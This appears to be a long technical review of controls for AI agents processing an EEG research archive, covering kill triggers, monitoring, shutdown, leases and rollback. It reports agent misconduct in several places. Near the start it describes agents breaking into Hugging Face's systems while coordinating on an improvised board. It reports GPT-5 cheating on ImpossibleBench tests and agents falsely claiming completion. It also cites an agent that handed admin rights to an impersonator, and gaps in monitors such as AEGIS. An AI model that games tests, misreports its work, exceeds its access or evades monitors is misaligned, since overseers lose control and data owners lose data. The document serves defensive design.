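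A real incident also suggests that impossible tasks are a risk. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. They had been exchanging messages on an improvised board. The 22% of the evaluation's tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By Bouke's calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. These figures measure unauthorized coordination rather than break-ins, and agents may discuss hard tasks more anyway.

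An agent also needs a working way to stop. In another incident in the same audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error blocked the command. It made seven more attempts to give up.

### Stopping too soon and claiming success

Measures against endless runs can make agents quit early. Zhang and colleagues told agents that they could answer from memory. On questions where the tool would have started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered from memory before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, which lets it think at length before acting, had a similar effect. Agents may also leave work unfinished with money still in their budget, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

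Falsely declaring success is worse, because nobody then looks for the missing work. Some hosts make this easy. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* can end its run by replying without a tool call, provided there is no error. With the same rule, an EEG agent could write "all 32 recordings processed" after processing only 29, and the run would count as complete.

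Pressure to finish can also lead an agent to pass the check without doing the task. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of these tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The published figures don't show how often it used that option, so having the option may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

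For the EEG batch, the host should decide whether the work is complete by counting the recordings that have passed the check. If the agent stops at 29, the host can return the names of the other three and let it continue. If the agent stops again, it should give a reason for each missing recording, and the summary table should list those three as unresolved. Omitting them would suggest that the agent had examined and rejected them.

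## What should stop a run outright, and how is the stop enforced?

A change to a raw recording should stop the run at once, whereas a progress test can allow a dozen fruitless calls before it suspends a run, because those calls do little harm. Software outside the agent has to make that decision and stop everything the agent has started, including any jobs on other machines.

### Refusing an action or stopping the run

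A control can act before, during or after a harmful action. If an enforcement point blocks an attempt to overwrite recording 0137, the recording stays intact and the agent can keep working. A hard stop usually reacts to something that has already happened, so it can only limit further harm. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, blocks a forbidden action beforehand, aborts or slows it while it is running, or suspends the run afterwards until a person rules on it.

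Some rules limit a running total, such as the number of files changed, where one more change may be harmless. *RATION* (2026) blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. When a call would exceed a threshold for normal behaviour, it holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. The threshold is therefore a warning, not a hard stop. If it started at 100 changed files, ten warnings would raise it to about 5,800, more than the number of recordings in the EEG archive. A lab that wants a firm maximum needs a second, fixed limit.

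### Triggers for a research archive

For the EEG run, the lab could use these triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed checksum on a raw file | Recording 0137 no longer matches its stored checksum | Cut off write access and end the run at once |
| Access outside the project | A script tries to open the list of participants' names | Refuse, then suspend the run |
| Excess outgoing data | The run tries to send more than 20 MB | Refuse, then suspend the run |
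| Exhausted budget | The agent has used all 120 calls | Save the results and end the run |
| Failed validation | The new summary table has 3,988 rows instead of 4,000 | Keep the old table and suspend the run |
| Lost monitor | The monitor has sent nothing for ten seconds | Suspend the run |

Running out of budget is a normal end to a run, so the agent can finish in an orderly way. A changed raw file is more serious, because the agent should not have been able to modify raw files. Either the permissions are wrong or something else altered the file, and the lab needs to find out which before allowing any more writes.

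A checksum is a hash of a file's contents, so changing even one byte almost certainly changes the checksum. The lab has to compute the checksums before the run and store them where the agent can't alter them. Checking them later requires rereading the files. At 500 MB per second, that takes 67 minutes for the whole archive and 32 seconds for a batch of 32 recordings, so the lab could check each batch when its run ends and the whole archive every night. This would reveal damage minutes or hours late, but before it spread to later analyses.

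A crashed monitor is easy to overlook because it reports no violations, just like one watching a well-behaved agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, holds that activity in tests of highly capable agents must stop if evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. Three US agencies published guidance on 16 October 2026 that also calls for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train and test such agents, but the reasoning applies to research labs too. The monitor should send a regular signal even when it has nothing to report, so that other software can detect when the signal stops.

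### How AEGIS watches a cluster job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which monitors agents on computing clusters. It is meant to detect agents that follow injected instructions while holding a researcher's valid credentials, and therefore pass every login and permission check.

Before the job starts, the lab declares what the agent may do. The researcher can write this profile, use a template or have a language model derive it from the task. In an invented notation, a profile for one EEG batch might read:

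```
data:       read /eeg/raw/batch-07, at most 20 GB
            write /eeg/derived/qc/batch-07
network:    the model's provider only, at most 20 MB sent
tools:      the EEG tools only
execution:  at most 6 hours, on one machine
data flow:  no exchange with other projects or agents
```

AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. A monitoring program on each machine then records system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. It watches six of them, which open files, read, write, connect to other machines, send data and start programs, so AEGIS records every file that a script opens. A check on tool calls would miss these.

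The monitoring program sends a signed report to a central verifier, once a second by default, and the verifier compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for links between agents, such as one agent reading a path shortly after another writes to it. This could reveal two agents passing a participant's name through a shared folder.

The response depends on how serious the violation is. The EEG cases in this table are illustrative:

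| Verdict | What AEGIS does | Possible EEG case | What the job can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limits its processor time and memory | It reads slightly more than 20 GB | Everything, but more slowly |
| Moderate | Revokes its access to shared files | It opens recordings from another batch | Compute and use the network |
| Severe | Suspends it | It connects to an unlisted server | Nothing until someone resumes it |
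| Critical | Ends it and revokes its credentials | It opens the list of names and sends data out | Nothing |

This ladder keeps the lab from losing a long computation over a small violation. However, the first two steps do little to protect raw data. A slowed script can still delete files, and on Linux a program that has already opened a file can normally keep using it after losing permission to open it. A lab should therefore go straight to suspension or termination when a violation threatens something it can't replace.

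An AEGIS profile can leave out a resource or set a limit that is too loose, so Li and colleagues recommend that a person review profiles where security matters most.

### Three trials per attack and 42 harmless actions

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real cluster machine against four classes of attack, in which the harmful influence came through shared storage, a shared machine, a compromised tool or cooperating agents. AEGIS detected each class in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 ms, largely because the team started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. An attack that began at a random moment would go unreported for half a second on average and a full second at worst. The delay was about 50 ms with reports every 100 ms, and five seconds with reports every ten seconds.

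Three detections in three trials are weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. Even if the trials had been a random sample of attacks in that class, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ is about 5%. The monitor also needs several kinds of rule. In a separate test on scripted activity, switching off any one of four specialised checks let one of the four attacks through, and a policy that checked only file paths caught none. One of the four checks, a search for known patterns of injected text, is off by default.

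The team also ran 42 harmless actions through the scripted test, and AEGIS raised no alerts. If p is the chance of a false alarm on each action and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^42. The highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^42 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 7%.

The actions probably weren't independent, because they came from only six workflows. If each workflow counts as one trial, the share of workflows with a false alarm could be as high as 39%.

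Much lower false-alarm rates would still matter. An EEG batch needs 96 calls, so if 1% of harmless calls caused an alarm, 62% of batches would have at least one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent harmless actions without an alarm. A lab can easily collect that many by running the monitor for a few weeks and recording its verdicts without acting on them.

### How much harm happens before the stop

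The harm done before a reactive stop takes effect is

H = r × d,

where r is the rate of harmful actions and d is the delay. The delay includes the wait for the next report, the time to judge it and the time to carry out the stop. If a script deletes 1,000 files a second and the stop takes effect after half a second, the lab loses 500 files. AEGIS's published delays end at detection, so the real loss would be higher. If Slurm needed another two seconds to suspend the job, the script would delete 2,500 files.

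| Activity | Rate | Harm after 0.5 seconds | Harm after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script deletes recordings | 1,000 per second | 500 recordings | All 4,000 |
| A script sends data out | 100 MB per second | 50 MB | 500 MB, or one recording |
| The agent writes wrong verdicts through tool calls | One every 10 seconds | At most one verdict | At most one verdict |
| One command deletes a whole volume | A single action | Everything | Everything |

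The last row describes what happened at PocketOS. At Kyoto University, where the faulty script deleted about 220 files a second, a stop after half a second would have limited the loss to about 110 files. An alarm that triggers only after a certain number of deletions adds that number to the loss, so a threshold of 1,000 would have raised the loss to about 1,110 files.

The lab can also use the formula to find the longest acceptable delay, d = H / r. To lose no more than ten files at 1,000 deletions a second, it has to stop the script within 10 ms. For irreplaceable recordings the acceptable loss is zero, and no reaction is fast enough. Deletion therefore needs a check beforehand, such as file permissions that the agent's account can't change. Li and colleagues accept that some resources may need controls that apply before an action runs. The six system calls AEGIS watches also don't include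 the one that deletes a file, so it would record the start of a deletion script but not the deletions.

Sending out personal data also needs a check beforehand, because nobody can reliably recall data once it has left the university. In AEGIS's tests, the median amount sent before detection was only 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the class of attack, but it was that low because the test attacks tried to send so little. A faster transfer could send 50 MB in the same half-second. Reactive stops work better against slow or reversible harm, such as wrong verdicts in a derived file.

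### Ending everything the agent started

A stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter or disable, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues, because otherwise it works only while the agent cooperates. The controls must also check who is giving the order. In one case the paper describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

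The software that runs an agent may report a stop before the work has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six common agent frameworks with small programs that used no language model. In every framework, an action could still take effect after the run had been reported as cancelled, usually because a tool was running in a separate thread. Timeouts varied more. In some frameworks, the action happened after a timeout had been reported, while the OpenAI Agents SDK would not set its own timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. Khan's remedy is to send every action through a gate outside the framework, which rejects any that arrive after the stop. The gate added about a millisecond per write, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

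Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why no single confirmation proves that a run has stopped. Applied to the EEG run, their point looks like this:

| Confirmation | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The host has acknowledged the cancellation | The host received the request | A script that is already running keeps writing |
| The agent's process has ended | That one process has ended | A queued job starts overnight |
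| The token server has revoked the agent's token | The token server no longer accepts that token | A sub-agent uses its own token |

Zhu and Wang's solution has two parts. A central record retires the run's authority, and every service that could still act for the run then refuses requests that depend on that authority. In their small test suite, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect when they only cancelled the task or only retired its authority centrally. The action was blocked when the receiving service also refused it. If a service can't confirm its state, they report the result as indeterminate, and they never count a timeout as a successful stop.

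Lu describes a coordinated shutdown that starts from a protected record of all the work each agent has begun or delegated. For the EEG run, it could go as follows:

1. The storage server, network gateway and job-submission program refuse new work from the run.
2. The shutdown program cancels queued jobs and scheduled tasks, including any task set to start when the agent falls silent.
3. The token server revokes the refresh token, the access tokens and every token derived from them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same demand for sub-agents' credentials. Storage servers that check tokens offline need the list of revoked tokens too.
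4. The shutdown program ends the agent and all its child processes.
5. A program outside the agent saves the validated results, the remaining budget, the logs and the refused calls.
6. A separate program checks for surviving processes, pending jobs and working tokens.

Ending every child process is difficult. *AutoSOTA* (2026), an automated research system, cleans up the whole process group when a run stops responding, but a program can start others outside its group, as some cluster software does. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, reports that in an early version of such a system, 15 simulation processes outlived the programs that supervised them. The later version finds every descendant of the original program, pauses them all so that none can start a new child that escapes, and searches again before ending them.

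A stop can also damage data by interrupting a write. Suppose the agent is rewriting the summary table in place and the stop comes after 2,300 of its 4,000 lines. Later analyses would leave out 1,700 recordings, possibly without any error message. The agent should therefore write the new table to a separate file, which replaces the old one in a single step once it is complete (an atomic write). Metere's system also lets a program check whether it still has permission before it begins a step it can't undo, so a pause is less likely to interrupt that step.

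When the budget runs out, the lab can give running programs 30 seconds to finish and save their current result. If a raw file has changed, it should stop them immediately, because a script deleting 1,000 files a second could delete 30,000 in those 30 seconds. Lu places the shutdown before the check that everything has stopped, so the check doesn't delay an emergency stop. Even a complete shutdown may not undo changes the agent has already made to another organisation's systems.

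### Leases that end when nobody renews them

A stop command may not reach the job if the network has failed. A lease avoids this problem by letting the job run only for a short time, after which the job stops without a command unless the lease is renewed.

In Metere's system, each process in a cluster job has a supervisor that sends a signed status message every second. A group of coordinating computers answers with a lease, which lasts ten seconds in the main tests. The supervisor checks the lease every 100 ms, pausing the process when the lease runs out and resuming it when a new one arrives. If the supervisor finds evidence of tampering, it ends the process permanently.

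The supervisor counts the lease from the moment it sent its status message and subtracts a safety margin. Suppose it sends the message at 12:00:00.0 and a coordinator grants ten seconds at 12:00:00.4. The coordinator's lease ends at 12:00:10.4. With a margin of half a second, the supervisor's lease ends at 12:00:09.5. The job therefore pauses before the coordinator's lease ends, and the lab can then start a replacement without two jobs writing to the same files.

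A short lease limits how long a job can run without contact, but it also makes brief, harmless faults more likely to interrupt jobs. With a ten-second lease, a 15-second network fault would pause every job on the affected machines. Pausing the jobs loses little work, whereas ending them would throw away hours of computing. Even a ten-second lease could let a fast script delete 10,000 files, so deletions of raw recordings still need to be checked before they run.

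Token expiry also works without a stop command, but it only cuts off access to services that check the token. The job can keep computing and writing to local files. A lease stops the process if the supervisor is working, and the scheduler's time limit is a useful fallback if the supervisor fails.

The system refused or halted work in all 12 simulated attacks. In another test, all 16 agents paused when the coordinators lost contact with one another. Supervision added about three seconds at the start of a job and had no measurable effect on computation speed. The tests ran on a single machine, so they can't show how leases behave on a large cluster, and Metere works for the company that develops the system.

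### Who may restart the run

A job can resume automatically after its lease lapses if the only problem was a lost connection. After any other hard stop, a person should decide whether to restart it. An automatic restart would probably run into the same corrupt file, wrong permission or injected instruction, and each restart could give the agent a new budget to repeat the damage.

Before a new run, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the run will use. The October guidance, as reported in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, goes further. Before restarting, organisations should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and record who accepted the remaining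 risk. The Vanguard USA adds that senior leadership should be satisfied with the level of risk. In a small lab, the researcher and whoever is responsible for the data could make that judgement.

Suppose the EEG run stopped because recording 0137 had changed. The researcher first finds out what wrote to the file and how it got permission, then restores the recording and checks the rest of the archive. The new run gets new credentials and only the old run's remaining budget. It can reuse old results that pass a repeat of the check, but it should start without the old conversation, which may still contain the text that misled the agent. If the run had stopped only because it used up its 120 calls, the researcher could look at the unfinished recordings, approve another 20 calls and continue from the last saved result.

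## How can an agent's changes to data be made reversible?

The changes an agent has made to files remain after its run ends. If the agent has overwritten recording 0137, the researcher needs a copy from before the run to restore it.

### Four ways to keep the old version

| Method | How it works | Use in the EEG archive |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable raw data | The storage system refuses any change to a file after its first write, so corrections go into new files | The 4,000 recordings |
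| Snapshots | The system records the state of a folder at one moment and keeps the old contents when a program later overwrites them | The quality-control results, every night |
| Versioned tables | Each write creates a new version, and a catalogue notes which version is current | The summary table |
| Soft deletion | A deleted file disappears from view, but the system erases it only after a waiting period | Results from earlier runs |

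Many snapshot systems keep old versions using copy-on-write, which stores only the parts that change. If the agent corrects one header field in every file in a working copy of the archive, a system that saves each changed file whole needs another 2 TB for the old versions. A system that tracks 128 KB blocks keeps only one old block per file, or about 0.5 GB in total.

All four methods fail if the agent's credential lets it destroy the recovery copy. This happened at PocketOS, where the agent's command also deleted the backups and bypassed Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions. In the EEG archive, a separate account should own the recordings so that the agent can't remove their read-only mark. Only the storage administrator should be able to delete snapshots, shorten the waiting period or run the cleanup program that erases old versions. The lab can test this by logging in with the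 agent's credential and trying to destroy every copy of a dummy file.

### Working on a branch

Programmers use Git to try out changes to code on a branch, a separate line of development that they can merge into the main version or abandon. Bauplan, a data platform, lets users do the same with tables. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes how an agent can use it. The agent reads production data (the tables that people rely on) and writes its results to a branch. A separate program, the verifier, then decides whether to merge the branch.

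Bauplan is a lakehouse, a system that keeps large tables as files in cloud storage, with a catalogue recording which files make up each table. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how it handles changes. Each write adds new files and leaves the old ones in place. The catalogue then records a commit, which lists the version of every table at that moment. A branch is a name that points to a commit, so creating one copies no data. In Bauplan's production records, 95% of branches took no more than about 80 milliseconds to create. When the agent writes a table, the agent's branch moves to a new commit, while main, the production branch, still points to the old one. A merge brings the new versions into main in one step.

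The verifier examines a branch and returns yes or no. Tagliabue and Greco took the idea from proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme in which a program's supplier also provides evidence that the program meets the user's safety conditions. They concede that a data verifier deals less with formal properties and more with what the tables mean to the business. The data's owner therefore has to know what a wrong table would look like and write a test for it.

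### When a pipeline fails after its first table

*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds three tables, each from the one before. In an EEG version, the first table lists the dead electrodes in each recording, the second shows which recordings are usable, and the third counts the usable ones in each age group. The first run completes all three tables. The agent then applies a stricter test for dead electrodes and starts a second run, which crashes after writing the first table.

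| Moment | Main, if runs write to it directly | Main, if runs use a branch |
|---|---|---|
| First run complete | Electrodes 1, verdicts 1, counts 1 | Electrodes 1, verdicts 1, counts 1 |
| Second run crashes | Electrodes 2, verdicts 1, counts 1 | Electrodes 1, verdicts 1, counts 1 |
| Repaired run complete | Electrodes 2, verdicts 2, counts 2 | Electrodes 2, verdicts 2, counts 2 |

Apache Iceberg, the table format that Bauplan builds on, guarantees that a write to one table either completes or has no effect. The crash doesn't violate this guarantee, because "electrodes 2" and "verdicts 1" are both complete tables, but they don't belong together. If the lab rejects recordings with more than six dead electrodes, the new electrode table might list nine for recording 0137 while the old verdicts still mark it as usable. A colleague who combined the two tables would get no error message. With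 direct writes, readers can see mismatched tables even during a successful run, until the last table is complete.

Bauplan prevents this by giving every run a temporary branch. The run writes all its tables there, and the platform tests them. The platform merges the branch into main only if the code and tests produce no errors. After a crash, the branch stays open so that someone can inspect the unfinished tables.

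Ordinary databases have long offered similar protection. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began and publishes all its changes together. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) explains that this works because one program controls both the computing and the storage. In many data pipelines, however, each step writes its own files to cloud storage. If a step fails just before reporting back, the software that started it can't determine what state the data is in.

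### What the Bauplan papers demonstrate

Bauplan Labs, which develops the platform, employs at least half of the people who wrote each of these four papers. Tagliabue and Greco call their prototype a feasibility demonstration, not a benchmark. They deliberately broke a pipeline by using incompatible versions of two Python packages, then asked an agent to repair it. They say that success varied greatly between models but give no rates. When models failed, as GPT-5-mini did, the production tables were unharmed. This supports the claim that branches keep an agent's accidental errors out of production, but nobody tried to attack the system. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* is a position paper that argues for the design without measuring it.

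*GitLake* reports millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of branches in real use, based on the company's own records. But *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, written about half a year earlier, claims millions of branches, so the true scale is unclear.

Sheng and colleagues found a flaw in their own system by modelling it in Alloy, a tool that searches small cases for violations of a rule. In one case, a run fails and leaves its branch open with a mixture of old and new tables. Another agent starts a new branch from there, does its own work and merges everything into main, including the mixture. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but agents could then no longer reuse the steps that had succeeded. *GitLake* leaves the problem to future work. Meanwhile, a lab could let agents read failed branches but refuse to merge any branch that descends from one.

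Tagliabue and Greco's claim that agents cannot damage production data depends on the agents' permissions. In *GitLake*'s sample program, the same client starts the run, reads the verifier's answer and performs the merge, so an agent with that client's key could merge without a check. Tagliabue and Greco note that removing the permission to merge into main makes human review necessary. The EEG lab should always withhold this permission from the agent, even when a program checks the changes instead of a person.

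### Updating the EEG summary table

A lab doesn't need a lakehouse to work this way. It can keep each version of its tables in a separate folder, with a small file called "current" that names the folder to use. Replacing that one file switches every table at once. An update could go as follows:

```
agent:      write the new tables in a new folder

verifier:   take away the agent's write access to that folder
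            check that the summary table has 4,000 rows,
                one for each recording
            check that each raw file matches its stored checksum
            check that each verdict matches its result file
            check that hand-corrected entries are unchanged
            count the verdicts that differ from the old table

if every check passes and at most 100 verdicts differ:
            point "current" to the new folder
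otherwise:  leave "current" alone and notify the researcher
```

The verifier has to remove the agent's write access before checking the table, because otherwise the agent could change it between the check and the switch.

Suppose the old table rejected 400 recordings and the new one rejects 620, because the agent rejected another 260 and accepted 40 that the old table rejected. The row count and checksums are correct, so only a comparison with the old table shows that 300 verdicts have changed. If 200 of the newly rejected recordings come from children, the researcher can see the bias before anyone analyses the data. The comparison can't show which table is right, since the old one may have been too lenient. The limit of 100 is only a starting point, which the researcher can adjust after a few supervised runs.

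If the researcher finds a mistake after the switch, they can undo the switch by pointing "current" back to the old folder. The agent therefore has less need to ask before it drafts a table. *GitLake* offers a command that restores a single table from an earlier commit. After a three-table run, the lab should restore all three, because restoring only one would create the kind of mixture of old and new tables that the merge prevented.

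### Colleagues' corrections and readers of a bad version

While the agent works on its branch, a colleague might correct 12 entries in the current table. Replacing that table with the agent's would erase those corrections. The verifier should compare both tables with the version the agent started from. If an entry has changed in only one table, the merged table takes that change. If the verdict on recording 0137 has changed in both tables and the new verdicts differ, a person has to decide. Bauplan has only about ten conflicts in 100,000 merge attempts, but code generates its tables. Conflicts would probably be more common in a table that people also correct by hand.

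If colleagues have corrected 30 entries since a bad merge, restoring the old version discards their work. The lab should instead create a new version that reverses the agent's changes and keeps the later corrections.

Agents can also overwrite one another's work by acting on outdated information. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents trying to cancel or modify the same customer orders. Locking an order only during each separate read or write let through about five contradictory changes per run. Atomix, their system for grouping an agent's actions into transactions, let none through in 100 runs. It put the transactions in order and aborted any that relied on data another agent had since changed.

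Restoring a table doesn't correct the analyses that have already used it. Bauplan stores the starting commit and the code with each run, so a lab could find and repeat every run that started from a bad version. The EEG lab could do the same if each analysis saved the name of the folder it read. But this wouldn't identify a collaborator who received the table by email.

The agent may also have outdated information after a rollback, because its conversation still describes the undone changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its files and keeps a memory of earlier attempts for the agent to learn from. If the agent received an injected instruction, the lab should discard that memory along with the old conversation.

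### What rollback cannot undo

Some effects remain after the lab has restored every file:

| What the agent did | What remains | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sent out personal data | Copies held by the recipients | Ask them to delete the data and inform those responsible for data protection |
| Published a wrong result | Downloads, citations and decisions based on it | Publish a correction or retraction |
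| Sent a wrong message | Whatever the recipient has read or done | Send an explanation |
| Used up a blood sample | No sample to test again | Ask the participant for another, if it would still serve |
| Spent 500 core-hours | A smaller computing allocation | Ask the facility for more time |

The last column lists compensating actions, which reduce or offset an effect without restoring the earlier state. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If a booking fails, the system can cancel the others in reverse order, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

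Atomix carries out reversible tool calls immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails, but it holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole transaction is ready. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, a system that relied on compensation sent it 80% of the time, one that restored a checkpoint and repeated the work sent it 40% of the time, and Atomix never sent it. All three delivered every legitimate email. But when the email was mislabelled as reversible, Atomix sent it in 60% of the trials, so the protection depends on classifying each tool correctly.

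*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines holding an agent's actions with rollback. It makes the agent's file changes in a temporary view that only the agent can see, and keeps messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole sequence of steps, including where the content of each message came from. In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time. The team built those workflows around categories of risk that Cordon targets, so the result is little evidence of how it handles other kinds of attack. In five scripted failures, Cordon also restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 checks.

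### Output checks in trusted research environments

Hospitals and population studies already hold outputs for review when researchers use their data. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers analyse personal data on a controlled system without taking the data away. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes how every output must pass through an airlock, where a reviewer either releases it or returns it for revision. If the output will become public, the reviewer has to consider what anyone could learn from it, including by combining it with earlier releases. An agent could work under the same arrangement, with permission to submit a quality report but not to release it.

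Brännvall and colleagues note that, as with personal data, nobody can recall statistics or a trained AI model's weights once others have copied them. An organisation can shut down a service that answers questions about the data, but recipients keep the answers it has already given.

Reviewers must rely on tests that can miss a leak. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test for identifying the people whose records trained a model, which wrongly flags one record in 1,000. With 1,000 training records, one false flag is expected, so a few real leaks would be hard to distinguish from chance. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published for consultation in July 2026, call for testing but don't explain how to design or validate the tests. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues argue that traditional checks don't adequately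 cover AI models. Their framework assigns duties to researchers and output checkers from a project's design to the model's release.

Agents could also produce outputs faster than people can check them. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) sets out principles for partly automating these checks. *GitLake* predicts the same bottleneck when people must review every merge.

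Rules for AI inside these environments are still changing. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, notes that software makers are building agents into VS Code and RStudio, two programs researchers commonly use. In December 2025, UK LLC, which runs an environment for data from long-term population studies, let researchers ask to bring in AI models but not export them (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned bringing in pre-trained models or their weights "under any circumstances" and still allowed no exports (UK LLC, 2026). The policy is about models, but an agent needs one, so researchers can't bring in their own agent and run it there. Connecting to an outside model would send participants' data past the airlock.

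### How often do agents recover?

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure, with and without a fault. In the main study, the fault was a lost confirmation: a change succeeded but the reply never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5% of runs without the fault, but recovered from it in only 46.7% of the cases where they had succeeded without it.

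In the EEG run, an agent might add 32 rows to a table, receive no reply and add them again. When agents in the study simply retried, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. The problem persisted with a larger commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which recovered in 21.1% of cases and produced duplicates in 65.6% of trials with simple retries.

Recovery depended on when the fault occurred. The table gives the rates for two commercial models on the four tasks that allowed all three kinds of fault:

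| Method | Before the change | During the change | After it, with the confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the current state, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It works only if the server supports it, and many servers in the test didn't. When the team added support to all 12 tasks, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33.2% to 97.2%. The EEG lab's fixed job names, such as "qc-batch-07", work the same way.

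No method worked well when a fault interrupted the change itself. Checking the current state recovered one of the four tasks. The other three failed because of a leftover lock file, a partial upload that the agent couldn't see and a half-finished change to a database. Branches avoid this problem for tables, since the lab can discard the unfinished branch and start again. UndoBench didn't include this kind of recovery in its comparison, partly because a lab can't take snapshots of outside services such as payment systems.

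Mohammadi and colleagues used a harsher test, in which 30% of tool calls failed during retail customer-service tasks. Agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), compared with 0–7% for most alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well, at 16 of 30 (53%), so Atomix's main advantage over that method is that it holds back irreversible actions.

Rollback can also save computing. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents repeated only the step that a tool failure had interrupted. After failures late in a task, two versions of this method completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals. The version that completed 27 used about 20% less energy per completed goal than a comparable restart. After early failures, when there was less finished work to preserve, the gain over a restart was much smaller and uncertain.

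### Storage costs and how long to keep old versions

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon, a database company, created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as humans did. If the EEG lab copied its 2 TB archive for each of 125 batches, it would need 250 TB. With copy-on-write, it stores only the new results, which take up at most about 6 GB under the earlier cap of 50 MB per batch.

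Saving space can make a database slower. *BranchBench* (Ang, 2026) compared several databases and found that those with fast branching could become 5 to 4,000 times slower to read as branches were built on other branches. Those that handled data quickly took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create or switch branches. None could support the tested agent workloads at scale. *Git4Data* (2026) later ran 1,000 agents at once, each on its own branch, and found that the agents' shared computing and data access caused more of the overhead than branching did. A lab with one agent and a small summary table is unlikely to notice these delays.

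Old versions have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake. A week's retention, as in Kyoto University's new backups, helps with a sudden loss but not with damage that goes unnoticed for longer. If someone opens a given recording about once every two years, at random times, the chance of noticing damage within seven days is 1 − e^(−7/730), or about 1%. A nightly checksum test shortens the delay to about a day for raw files, but it can't detect wrong verdicts in a summary table, which may go unnoticed until a paper is under review. That table is small enough to keep many old versions. At 100 bytes per row, each version takes 400 KB, so saving one every day for ten years would take about 1.5 GB.

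Participants may also withdraw and ask the lab to erase their data. Their recordings could remain in snapshots, old tables and failed branches, where the safeguards that stop agents from deleting data also block legitimate deletions. The lab therefore needs a way to delete one participant's data from every copy, and a named person, not the agent, should hold the credential for it.

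## When should the agent ask a person, and does asking help?

A lab can restore an old summary table but can't recall an email containing participants' names, so an agent can escalate to a named person before sending one. The usual rule is to ask when the agent's confidence is low, when nobody could undo the action, or when the action would cost more than a set limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to apply such a rule. Software blocks any action that a "deny" rule covers, allows any that an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. Which of these happens depends on whether someone could reverse the action and how much damage a mistake would do.

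### A threshold for asking

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action costs the lab L. Asking costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches a share q of the errors. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the lab pays c and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

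q × p × L > c.

If a perfect reviewer (q = 1) spends $20 worth of time on each question, asking is justified when p is above 10% for a reversible error that costs $200 to fix, and above 0.02% for an irreversible error that costs $100,000.

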